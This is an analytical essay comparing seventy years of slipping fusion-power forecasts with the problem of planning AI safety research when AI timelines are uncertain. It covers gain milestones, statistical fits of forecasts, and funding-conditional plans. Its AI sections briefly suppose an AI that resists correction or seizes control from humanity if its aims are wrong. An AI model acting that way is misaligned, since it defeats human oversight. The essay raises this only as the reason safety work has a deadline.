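# What receding fusion energy forecasts teach about planning safety research under uncertain AI timelines

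## What does it mean for a forecast to recede, and why does it matter to safety planners?

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Physicists have worked since the 1950s on machines that would turn it into electricity, and for most of that time they and their funders have predicted dates for the first power plant. As each date approached, they tended to replace it with a later one. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) want to finish certain work before AI becomes able to change civilisation, but nobody knows when that will be. Fusion provides about seventy years of evidence on how forecasts slip and how funders and planners respond, though not on when AI will reach that point.

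### From hot fuel to a power station

Most fusion projects aim to join deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The products weigh slightly less than the ingredients, and the lost mass becomes a great deal of energy, as Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot and dense and stay together long enough to react. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel, uses magnets to hold the hot fuel, which is a plasma (a gas of charged particles). Laser machines crush a tiny capsule of fuel in an instant.

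Physicists track progress by the gain, written Q, which is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Scientific breakeven is a gain of 1. According to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), the first machine to pass it was Livermore's laser, the National Ignition Facility, which reached 1.5 on 5 December 2022. The laser set its record gain of 4.13 in April 2025, when it produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). No other machine had passed 1 by August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a blog post for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that expects its own tokamak to be next.

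The second milestone is net electricity, and it lies a good deal further up. Wurzel (2026), in *Fusion Physics · Part 1*, follows the power around a simple plant. If the heating power is P, then (Q + 1)P leaves the vessel, because the heat that went in comes out again along with the fusion energy. A turbine turns some fraction *a* of this into electricity, and the heating system turns a fraction *b* of its electricity back into heat in the fuel. The plant only just feeds itself when

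*a* × *b* × (Q + 1) = 1, or Q = 1/(*ab*) − 1.

If a steam turbine converts a third of the heat to electricity and the heating system is perfectly efficient, a fusion plant needs a gain of 2 to power its own heating, as the British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955. The required gain rises to 4 with radio-wave heating at 60% efficiency and to 29 with a laser at 10%. These gains leave no electricity for pumps, refrigerators or customers. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, estimate that practical power probably needs a gain of about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers. Europe plans to have a demonstration plant, the first plant meant to deliver net electricity, by 2050, with a net output of about 500 megawatts, according to ITER, the international project that is building a very large experimental tokamak in France.

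The third milestone, a commercial plant, also has to make money. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed an "economic Q", a plant's revenue divided by its cost, which has to exceed 1 (Physics World, *Researchers propose ‘economic Q’ metric for judging fusion power plant viability*). Many of the plant's other requirements have little to do with gain. The Livermore laser fires one to three times a day, but a laser power plant would need to fire about ten times a second, as the physicist Arianna Gleason pointed out in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (May 2026). Reactor walls have to survive years of radiation, and the plant has to breed its own tritium.

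### One word for several milestones

The National Ignition Facility's 2022 shot released 3.15 megajoules, and there are at least three correct figures for its gain, depending on which energy input is counted. The gain was around 10 relative to the roughly 0.25 megajoules that reached the fuel capsule, 1.5 relative to the 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and about 0.01 relative to the 300 megajoules that the laser drew from the grid. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) gives all three figures.

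So John Holdren, a plasma physicist and former White House science adviser, could call breakeven "still unsolved after 70 years" in a text updated three years after that shot. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), Holdren compares electricity out with electricity in, and by that measure Livermore's best shot returned about an eightieth of what it used. Holdren and the laboratory agree on the measurements but use "breakeven" for two different milestones.

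The same confusion surrounds ITER. Its goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, and ITER states that the machine will not produce electricity. Yet in 2007 a reporter on US public radio told listeners that it should make "10 times more power than it sucks up", a quote included in New Energy Times' *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives*, a critic's collection. Krivit (2023), in *ITER's net loss*, calculates that a power plant built to ITER's design would have a net loss of at least 80 megawatts of electricity across the whole site, and blames the project's publicity for much of the confusion.

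Fusion forecasts don't always specify which milestone they predict. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, gathered 45 publications from four decades and sorted their "years away" estimates into those for demonstration plants and those for commercial plants. Where a publication did not specify, they judged from context, and their table shows how hard that was. It counts the joke that fusion is always 30 years away as a commercial forecast in 2020 and as a demonstration forecast in 2021. It also counts a date for the first burning plasma, which is a physics result, as a forecast for a demonstration plant. A 2005 history of the American programme put commercial power "another fifty years away", and the table lists this once as 50 years and once as 70. I don't much blame the compilers, since the literature they read is no clearer.

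Current forecasts show the same gap. Physics World reports that 71% of 65 fusion companies expect a first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, while Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. Both could be right if the first plant sells its power at a loss.

### Horizon and implied date

A forecast's implied date is the year in which it predicts an event will happen, and its horizon is the number of years from the forecast to that date. Someone who wrote in 1990 that fusion was 30 years away gave a horizon of 30 years and an implied date of 2020.

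A forecast recedes when, over a series of forecasts, the implied date moves later. Each calendar year adds one year to the implied date, and any shrinking of the horizon takes something off:

change in implied date per year = 1 + change in horizon per year.

The implied date stays the same only if the horizon shrinks by one year every year. The table starts from the 1990 forecast and shows where four ways of updating it would have led by 2010.

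| Horizon, per calendar year | Horizon in 2010 | Implied date in 2010 | Slip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by one year | 10 years | 2020 | None |
| Shrinks by half a year | 20 years | 2030 | Half a year |
| Stays the same | 30 years | 2040 | One year |
| Grows by one year | 50 years | 2060 | Two years |

The second row is the misleading one, because forecasters can truthfully report that fusion is getting closer, since 20 years is less than 30, even though the date has slipped by a decade. Real forecasts may well have behaved this way. In a loose straight-line fit by Takeda and colleagues, the forecast wait for a demonstration plant shrinks by only a quarter of a year for each year that passes.

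The old joke describes the third row. The earliest printed version in Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* is from 1990. It came from the physicist Robert Park, who added that fusion by then seemed to be 60 years away. His addition is closer to the fourth row. So is the version in Turchi (2022), *Fusion power's future*, which draws on 60 years in the field. In that version, the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30. For a programme that began in 1955, the promised dates would be 1975, 1995 and 2015. This is a recollection with suspiciously round numbers, but the arithmetic is sound.

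A forecast that fusion is a certain number of years away implies a date only if we know when the forecast was made. In 2023, Takeda and colleagues concluded that scientists believed fusion was 17.8 years away, which implies a date around 2041. In May 2026, Takeda told Gizmodo that scientists "now" believe it is 17.8 years away. Taken literally, that implies 2044, three years later, even though Takeda was only repeating the old result. Forecasts also need to refer to the same milestone to be comparable. If a forecaster in 1990 meant a demonstration plant and one in 2010 meant a commercial plant, the implied date moves later even though nobody has changed their mind.

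Some forecasts give only a date, while others are conditional, meaning they hold only if a stated condition is met. In fusion, that condition is usually funding. Ma told Gizmodo that progress will come "in proportion to resources and funding", whether that takes one decade or five. In the same article Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, argued that the optimistic dates had assumed adequate and sustained funding, which governments never provided. If that is right, the missed dates do not refute the forecasts. But it is easy to add a condition after a date has been missed, so it matters whether the forecasters stated it at the time. Conditions and other qualifications are also easily lost when forecasts are retold. A 2020 article held that recent advances "could potentially" bring fusion power to the grid "as soon as the 2040s", but the table by Takeda and colleagues lists this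 as 20 years, without the qualification.

### AI timelines and the deadline

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. People who give a single year often mean the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Someone with a median of 2035 can consistently assign a 10% chance to arrival before 2029 and a 10% chance to no arrival this century, so they wouldn't be very surprised if 2035 passed without transformative AI. The fusion forecast "thirty years away" gives no such range, which is one reason fusion forecasts look so wrong in hindsight.

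Transformative AI means AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Others set the threshold at AI that could seize control from humanity if its aims were wrong, or at AI that leaves half of all workers permanently unemployable. AI could reach these thresholds years apart, and it would be hard to say exactly when it had reached any of them. Economists have no agreed measure of technological progress, and it may take years to tell permanent unemployment from temporary unemployment.

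Forecasters can be more precise if they choose a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. The answer to that question can be checked, but a planner who uses it must also forecast how long after the milestone the world changes, which may be harder. By the end of 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks of a day or more, which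 is still some way from a doubling of technological progress. The eight-hour milestone falls short of transformative AI roughly as scientific breakeven falls short of a power station.

Safety researchers accept the vague threshold because it marks their deadline. Much of their work is on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. If a system strong enough to resist correction arrives with the wrong aims, a method for preventing this is of little use a year later. Governments would also need to have laws and inspection schemes in place beforehand. A project's usefulness therefore depends on how its lead time, the years it needs to produce usable results, compares with the years that remain.

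A delay in fusion hurts the government funding it, which wants the power plant, but a delay in AI gives safety researchers more time to work. The delay can still hurt safety research if funders stop listening after the first forecast date passes, or if researchers have used all their resources on projects that only made sense for that date.

### Early, late and never

Transformative AI could arrive early, late or never. In the early case it arrives within about three years, which from December 2026 means by the end of 2029. In the late case it arrives after that but within this century. In the never case it does not arrive this century, either because the technology runs into limits or because people choose not to build it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that expert forecasts neither rule in nor rule out arrival soon. The border between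 early and late also moves, because the three years are counted from the date of the forecast. Anyone who predicts arrival "within three years" every January is making a forecast that recedes by a year each year.

Safety planners have to start work before anyone knows which case holds. A test for a model that a company will release next spring can be useful if AI arrives early. A doctorate takes about five years and a new research field perhaps ten, so neither helps much if AI arrives in 2028, but both may be more useful than any quick project if it arrives in 2045. Planners cannot avoid the choice by waiting for better evidence, because decisive evidence may come only when AI arrives, and a ten-year project started then would finish ten years too late. Money and people committed to one case are mostly unavailable for the others, so anyone who funds or does this work is already betting on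 some mixture of the three, even if they have never written it down.

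## How far have fusion forecasts receded?

In 1955 the president of a United Nations conference predicted useful electricity from fusion by 1975. In 2023 a review of the literature put the first plant at around 2041. The predicted date had receded 66 years in 68 years, so the expected wait had only fallen from 20 years to about 18. How forecasts changed in between is harder to establish, because the early record consists of a few famous predictions and many later forecasters repeated one another.

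### Dates that have passed

Homi Bhabha, an Indian physicist, was president of the first conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva. In his opening address, he ventured that someone would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner within the next two decades" (reprinted in a commemorative booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA, 2008). TIME's *The Atomic Future*, written that same month, reported that he predicted useful electric power by 1975 and insisted that this was conservative.

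A later speech published by the IAEA argued that the forecast had come true "in some sense", since within twenty years researchers had used tokamaks to confine a plasma at about 12 million degrees and had detected neutrons from it. That defence works for the version of the forecast that promised a "method", but not for the version that promised electric power. According to Modern Power Systems, when reporters at the next Geneva conference asked how long fusion would now take, Bhabha stuck to his original date and answered "twenty minus two".

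Forecasts at that conference, in September 1958, were more cautious. Early that year, the British physicist John Cockcroft had told the press he was 90% certain that a British machine called Zeta had achieved controlled fusion, and one newspaper had announced "a sun of our own". By September he endorsed his colleague Peter Thonemann's view that breakeven might take ten years, and that it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. The American physicist Edward Teller expected fusion energy before the end of the century. The best forecast of the conference came from H. de Laboulaye, a deputy director general of the IAEA, who gave no date. He wrote in an internal memorandum that industrial fusion was very far away, if any of the methods worked at all.

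Ten years later, the nuclear engineer David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might then need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. If development took the full five years to begin, that would put fusion on the grid between 1993 and 2003. Temming recalls in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* that *Science News* ran the forecast under the words "Power within 30 years".

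In *Fusion*, Richard Post (1971) forecast first applications in the 1980s, with the economic side well under way by 1990. He made this conditional on five good years of physics and on growing budgets, and he admitted that fusion researchers had a history of celebrating too early. His optimism came from a result on the Soviet T-3 tokamak, a rival to the design he worked on in California. For years, experiments had suggested that plasma leaks out of a doughnut-shaped magnetic field faster as it gets hotter, which would have made a reactor unworkable. But T-3 held a plasma of about 10 million degrees for about 10 milliseconds, within a factor of three of the time predicted by the simplest theory of leakage.

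By the 1990s the official dates were further off. The American programme aimed for a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040. A panel of President Clinton's science advisers found these dates reasonable if the money was available, but warned of a "strong probability" that it would not be, according to AIP's *Details of PCAST Report on U.S. Fusion Energy Program* (1995).

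Private companies then began making short-term forecasts again. In late 2021, the start-up Helion announced that it would demonstrate net electricity by 2024. Sam Altman, its chairman and a major investor, wrote in 2022 that by 2024 the company would have answered every question needed to design a generator that could be mass-produced. Becker (2025) reported in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* that 2024 passed with no news of a breakthrough.

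| Year | Forecaster | Milestone | Horizon (years) | Implied date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Controlled fusion energy; in the press, useful electricity | 20 | 1975 | No useful electricity yet |
| 1958 | Thonemann, Cockcroft | Breakeven | 10 | 1968 | Scientific breakeven in 2022 |
| 1958 | Thonemann, Cockcroft | Knowing whether an economic plant is practicable | 20 or more | 1978 or later | Still unknown |
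| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid | 25 to 35 | 1993 to 2003 | Missed |
| 1971 | Post | First applications, if budgets grow | 9 to 18 | 1980s | Missed |
| 1995 | US programme | Demonstration reactor, if funded | 30 | 2025 | Missed |
| 1995 | US programme | Commercial plants, if funded | 45 | 2040 | Not yet due |
| 2021 | Helion | Net electricity from a prototype | 3 | 2024 | Missed |
| 2022 | Altman | All design questions resolved | 2 | 2024 | Missed |

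People remember forecasts like these because they failed, so the table is a poor guide to what physicists in general believed. It leaves out de Laboulaye and Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who responded to Bhabha in 1955 by calling fusion a long-range project. Estimating a rate of slippage would require a larger and less hand-picked collection of forecasts.

### Forty years of "years away"

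The best attempt at such a collection is the review by Takeda and colleagues. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for works on fusion that also contained phrases such as "years away", "how many years" and "always years". They screened titles, then abstracts, then full texts, and followed references to find more. They ended up with 45 works published between 1985 and 2022, including technical reports, magazine articles and editorials. A few works gave dates for both a demonstration plant and a commercial one, so the collection holds 49 estimates, 23 for demonstration plants and 26 for commercial ones. Where a work gave a range, they used the midpoint.

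They first fitted a straight line to each group, plotting the horizon against the year of publication. The slip is one year plus the change in the horizon for each year of publication.

| | Demonstration plant | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Change in horizon, per calendar year | −0.25 years | −0.43 years |
| Slip in implied date, per calendar year | 0.75 years | 0.57 years |
| Implied date on the line in 1985 | 2015 | 2034 |
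| Implied date on the line in 2022 | 2043 | 2055 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 7% | 8% |
| p-value of the slope | 0.21 | 0.17 |

On these lines, the forecast date for a demonstration plant receded by 28 years over 37 years, and the date for a commercial plant receded by 21. The expected waits therefore shrank, which Takeda and colleagues present as progress that refutes the cynics. But if the lines continued, the wait would reach zero only in about 2105 for a demonstration plant and about 2100 for a commercial plant. Neither date is credible, especially since the commercial plant would come before the demonstration plant.

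The text of the paper also swaps the two slopes in one sentence, giving −0.43 for demonstration plants and −0.25 for commercial ones, but the next sentence and the table of results have them the right way round. With the slopes swapped, the demonstration line would give a wait of minus 333 years in 2000.

Takeda and colleagues then fitted a parabola to the forecasts for demonstration plants and a cubic to those for commercial plants. These curves explain far more of the variation (34% and 45%) and are statistically significant (p = 0.017 and 0.004). Both rise and then fall, with the forecast wait peaking at 53.0 years in 2001 for a commercial plant and at 29.2 years in 2006 for a demonstration plant. Takeda and colleagues link the 2001 peak to successful tokamak experiments in Britain and Japan in the late 1990s, and the 2006 peak to the large public projects and the arrival of private companies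 around 2010. They say they cannot tell whether the companies caused the new optimism or only benefited from it.

The 2023 paper concludes that fusion was forecast to be 19.3 years away thirty years before publication, 28.3 years away twenty years before, 27.8 years away ten years before, and 17.8 years away at publication. These figures imply arrival dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The forecast date slipped by 19 years in the first decade, by nearly 10 in the second, and not at all in the third. If that is right, fusion forecasts had largely stopped receding by the time the paper appeared.

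### How much the fits can bear

The straight lines are weak evidence of a trend in the horizon. If there were no trend, chance would still produce a slope this steep about one time in five for demonstration plants and one time in six for commercial ones. So we can't tell from the estimates whether the wait is slowly shrinking or constant, as in the joke.

If the forecast date had stayed fixed, the slope would be −1, not 0. The published p-values and the number of estimates imply that the date for demonstration plants slipped by roughly 0.3 to 1.2 years per year (95% range), which excludes a fixed date. For commercial plants the range is about −0.1 to 1.2, which just includes zero, the value for a fixed date. Both ranges are too narrow because they treat the estimates as independent. For example, the collection includes two editions of the same book, *Fusion: The Energy of the Universe*, which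 said in both 2005 and 2012 that a plant could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years.

By a count of the quotations, 11 of the 26 estimates for commercial plants are versions of the joke. One comes from a book that set out to "dispel the notion" that fusion is always 50 years away, yet Takeda and colleagues recorded it as a forecast of 50 years. Another comes from a chapter that Takeda co-wrote. They argue that an author who repeats a number probably shares the sentiment, which is hard to accept when the author repeats it to deny it. They also searched for "always years", which was bound to find the joke.

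Removing the jokes steepens the line for commercial plants only to about −0.6, which reduces the slip to about 0.4 years per year, and the slope is still not significant (p is about 0.23). The jokes could affect the curve more, because the number in them rose from 25 or 30 in 1986 to 50 around the turn of the century, then fell to 40 and back to 30. Takeda and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in expert opinion.

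The four headline numbers match points on the fitted parabola at ten-year intervals, so they are not averages of estimates made at the time. Before 2000 the collection has just one estimate for a demonstration plant, a remark from 1989 that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". The figure of 19.3 years, and so the whole of the large slip in the first decade, depends on that remark and on the shape of the curve. Because a parabola keeps falling once it has turned downwards, this one reaches zero in about 2031 if extended, more than seventy years before the straight line through the same 23 estimates does.

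The evidence for the recent plateau is stronger. The four demonstration estimates from 2010 to 2016 imply 2030, 2036, 2042 and 2050, with a median of 2039. The eleven from 2020 to 2022 have a median of 2040. Four estimates are not many, but this comparison does not depend on a fitted curve. The later group relies on targets set by companies and national programmes, which have an interest in naming a near date, and those dates had not yet passed when the estimates were made.

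The collection also starts too late to test the joke properly. Its earliest entry is from 1986, after Bhabha's date and most of Post's decade had passed. Forecasters in the 1950s gave horizons of about 20 years, much like those of the early 2020s, so a series that began in 1955 would probably show horizons rising and then falling, with little net change. From Bhabha's prediction to the review's 2041, the forecast date slipped by 0.97 years per year. I would treat that figure only as a rough check, because it compares one man's prediction with a point on a curve.

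### The dates on offer in late 2026

Helion has the nearest of fusion's many new target dates. It still gives 2028 for Orion, its first commercial plant, but has changed what it expects to happen that year. Neuhauser (2026) found in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining the term. An executive said over the summer that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and that full power would come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Helion's contract with Microsoft requires the plant to connect to the grid and start operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether it must supply any electricity by then.

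Helion has also reworded the goal it missed in 2024. Its prototype was supposed to produce "net electricity", meaning more than the machine consumes. The goal is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", and any amount would count. Helion says "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, but the term has a common meaning and the new goal is much easier. A forecast can evidently recede in this way even if its date doesn't change, and a study that records only years would miss it.

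Two physicists published doubts about Helion's approach in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like the prototype probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's ions probably would not stay much hotter than its electrons, as the design requires. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than past estimates assume, and before the ions cool. Outsiders have trouble judging Helion's claims because the company publishes little. Helion still expanded its latest funding round to $500 million by mid-September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

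Commonwealth Fusion Systems has a more conventional plan. In May 2025 it expected to complete SPARC, its experimental tokamak, in 2026. In August 2026 Shankland still described net energy from SPARC as yet to come. Tyler August reported in June, in *Less Than 10 Years?* (2026), that the company had applied to connect a commercial plant to the grid in the 2030s. Pacific Fusion, which crushes its fuel with pulses of electric current, broke ground on a test site in New Mexico in late August, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026).

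| Who | Milestone | Date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | "Initial operations" of its first plant | 2028 | 2026 |
| Helion | Full power at that plant | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest | 2026 |
| Pacific Fusion | Net energy from fusion | Early 2030s | 2025 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Grid connection for a commercial plant | 2030s | 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Prototype plant complete | 2040 | 2023 |
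| US National Academies | Pilot plant running | 2040 | 2021 |
| Japanese researchers | Fusion generator feasible | 2050s at the latest | 2022 |
| European programme | Demonstration plant starts operating | 2050s | 2019 |
| Holdren | Successful commercial reactor | Not before 2050 | 2026 |

The national dates come from the review by Takeda and colleagues, so they are several years old. Europe's date had already slipped a little. A 2012 roadmap aimed for fusion electricity by 2050, but a 2019 article on the roadmap gave the demonstration plant's start-up date as some time in the 2050s. Becker puts a plant based on ITER in the 2050s at the earliest.

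The private dates are about ten years earlier than the public ones, and much of the disagreement is over how long a new machine takes to work well. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion experiments have always needed 10 to 15 years to get from first operation to near peak performance. None of the companies' timelines include this period. If SPARC had started up in 2026 and followed the same pattern, it would approach its best results between 2036 and 2041. SPARC is also only an experiment, which can run for about 30 seconds at a time. A power plant would also need a blanket, the layer around the plasma that turns the energy of neutrons into usable heat, and nobody has built one at full scale.

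Commonwealth answers that SPARC relies on well-tested physics and that newer magnets allow a much smaller machine, which is quicker to build. Turchi points out that engineers used to tell the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which now drives hundreds of spacecraft. According to Turchi, electric propulsion succeeded because tests were cheap and frequent, while fusion machines have so far been too large and expensive to test that way. Smaller machines might make such testing possible. This seems to me the best reason to take the companies' dates seriously, though it is a reason to expect faster learning in general, not fusion by any particular year.

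Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. In the Belfer Center notes, as updated in January 2026, he starts with the best tokamak result with reactor fuel, from the Joint European Torus in England in late 2023. The machine averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds, a third of the power that heated the plasma. Holdren estimates that this would have made about 7 megawatts of electricity, while the machine drew about 500, roughly 70 times as much. A practical plant would also have to run almost continuously. He thinks laser fusion is further off, partly because each fuel pellet costs about $10,000 and would have to cost a few cents. Even a working reactor might be too expensive to compete, since most of the cost is the machine and very little is the fuel. McCrone (2026), in *The Big Questions Facing Nuclear Fusion Energy*, raises the same doubt about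 price but allows that reactors might produce energy reliably within 10 to 20 years.

Holdren has worked on fusion since the 1960s, but he admits that he has not followed it closely since 2017, and his 2050 date is a personal bet that isn't based on a model. His own dates have also moved later. A committee he chaired in 1989 put large-scale commercial use at "probably 2030 and beyond". In the mid-1990s he co-chaired the presidential review that found 2040 a reasonable goal if funding was provided. His date has moved from 2030 to 2050 in 37 years, a slip of a little over half a year per year, which is close to the rate on the straight line for commercial plants.

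## Were the forecasts wrong, or was the money never provided?

Many fusion researchers deny that their field has broken its promises. They argue that the forecast dates depended on funding that governments never provided. Their best evidence is a US government plan from July 1976, in which planners estimated year by year what a demonstration plant would cost and how soon each level of spending would produce one.

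### Five budgets and five dates

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) begins by listing five variables that set the pace of fusion development. Physics results and engineering results are technical variables. The country's need for fusion power, how soon it wants results, and how much it spends are policy variables. The planners knew that others would decide the policy, so they drew up five alternative programmes, which they called Logics, rather than predict it.

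In Logic I, the government supports research at an arbitrary level to gain basic understanding, and at that pace a practical system "might never be built". In Logic II, budgets grow, but each new project waits until money is available. In Logic III, projects start when the science justifies them, and in Logic IV, they start as soon as the programme has defined a need for them. In Logic V, the programme gets staff, sites and money on request and builds large machines as fast as is practical.

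The costs below are in constant 1978 dollars and run from fiscal year 1978 until the demonstration plant starts up.

| Path | Demonstration plant | Total cost | Annual budget in 1978 | Peak annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $303 million | $855 million (2000) |
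| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $410 million | $1,041 million (1995) |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $437 million | $1,329 million (1990) |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $650 million | $2,196 million (1983) |

A faster programme saves money, up to a point, because it runs its laboratories for fewer years. Operations cost $10.1 billion over the 28 years of Logic II but $8.3 billion over the 16 years of Logic IV. Logic V loses this advantage because it builds more machines in parallel, which nearly doubles construction costs.

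The planners treated Logic III as their reference case, and its main line was a series of four tokamaks. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which would burn deuterium and tritium, was due to start in mid-1981. A machine to test ignition, when fusion reactions keep the fuel hot by themselves, would follow in 1985. An experimental reactor producing net electricity would start in 1991, and the demonstration plant in 1998.

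The 1998 date depended on physics and engineering results as well as money. On the same funding path, the planners expected a plant in 1995 if the physics and engineering went well and in 2005 if they went badly. If an assessment in 1979 found the physics poor, the planners would reconsider in 1982, and they gave no date for that case. People who cite the plan today usually mention only the funding.

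### What the programme received

Stephen Dean chaired the committee that wrote the plan and later ran a foundation that promotes fusion. His *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) plots the budgets that Logic III required against those Congress provided. The table compares them for four years, with the actual budgets converted to 1978 dollars using the consumer price index. The 1986 budget comes from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, and the other three come from Dean.

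| Fiscal year | Logic II required | Logic III required | Actual budget | Actual as share of Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $506 million | $794 million | $215 million | 27% |
| 1990 | $613 million | $746 million | $159 million | 21% |
| 1995 | $600 million | $1,041 million | $156 million | 15% |
| 1997 | $582 million | $703 million | $91 million | 13% |

A broader price index would raise the actual figures a little but would not close the gap. Even the 1986 budget was smaller than the $248 million that Logic III allowed for operations alone in 1978. According to Dean, the United States never built any of the large machines meant to follow the one at Princeton.

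Spending has not caught up since. The American fusion science budget was $790 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. That is about $160 million in 1978 dollars. At that rate, it would take nearly a century to cover the projected cost of Logic III.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented a popular version of this comparison in 2012, in Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions*. Their chart shows four curves that lead to a reactor, a business-as-usual line that never does, now known as "Fusion Never", and the actual budgets in black. Slashdot's *Can nuclear fusion put the brakes on climate change* includes a *New Yorker* passage that puts the "Fusion Never" line at about a billion dollars a year. The British physicist Steven Cowley says there that actual spending has been close to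 "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there".

The planners warned that a reactor might never come if the pace of Logic I continued, so "never" on its own overstates what they wrote. They did not calculate a threshold below which fusion was impossible, and the chart doesn't establish one either.

### A forecast whose condition failed

Fusion's defenders argue that the lack of a fusion plant in 1998 does not refute the forecast, because the forecast was conditional on funding that did not come. Similarly, if a builder promises a house within a year provided the client pays every month, and the client stops paying in March, the lack of a house at Christmas does not show that the builder's forecast was wrong.

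The argument is stronger here than in most such cases, because the planners stated in advance how much money their forecast required each year. They also forecast what would happen without the money, and so far they have been right. Other plans also depended on budget increases. Dean recounts that in 1990 a government panel set 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, assuming the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. According to AIP, the official plan of 1995 called for $366 million in 1996, rising later to $860 million. Congress provided $244 million for 1996.

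So the MIT researchers could answer in 2012 that fusion was about $80 billion away, rather than a number of years. They conceded that a few predictions from the 1950s had been too optimistic but thought the field's reputation was otherwise undeserved. Paz-Soldan takes the same view in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, arguing that funding was at a "sub-critical level" for much of the field's history and that the programme stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough to solve all the problems.

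So the 1998 forecast has not been refuted, but it has not been shown to be right either. We cannot tell from the American budget record whether Logic III was sound or fusion was too hard to finish by 1998 on any budget, because in either case we would expect no plant after decades of low spending.

There is also the matter of what a forecast is for. A government deciding how to generate electricity in the 1990s needed the overall chance of a plant, not the chance on a favourable assumption. Since a plant without funding was very unlikely,

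chance of a plant by 1998 ≈ chance of full funding × chance of a plant by 1998 given full funding.

Suppose the programme had a one in five chance of getting its money and an even chance of success with it. Its overall chance of success was then only 10%. The planners had good reason to leave the odds of funding to others, but anyone who repeated "1998" without mentioning the funding condition was making a much bolder forecast than theirs. AI forecasts that assume continued growth in investment are conditional in the same way.

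### Projects that did get their money

To test the defence that the money was never provided, we can look at projects that received most of the funding they requested, such as the Princeton tokamak. It started in December 1982, about a year and a half behind the 1976 schedule, which is respectable for a new kind of machine. But it didn't burn deuterium and tritium, its main purpose, until December 1993.

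The National Ignition Facility is a better test of whether the forecasts were wrong, because its money came from the nuclear weapons programme and so escaped the cuts to magnetic fusion. In *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002), Dean put its cost at $2.2 billion and expected ignition some time after 2010. Two years later he gave the date as "around 2010". The facility cost $3.5 billion to build and $380 million a year to run, according to Scientific American's *Why Nuclear Fusion Won’t Solve the Climate Crisis*.

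Livermore finished the laser in 2009. According to Wurzel and Hsu, the fuel first ignited and the burn began to spread in a shot in August 2021. That shot still fell short of scientific breakeven, which the US National Academies' definition of ignition requires. Livermore reached breakeven in December 2022, about twelve years late.

Lack of money does not explain the delay well, because most of the delay came after the laser was complete. The target date depended on calculations that a pellet would ignite at a certain input energy if the compression stayed perfectly spherical. The pellets did not ignite as calculated, so physics probably caused most of the delay. The evidence for bad management is much weaker. A contributor to an online forum thread, *Current State of Nuclear Fusion Power*, blames mismanagement for part of the delay and for the growth of a budget that started at a little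 over $1 billion, but offers no supporting documents.

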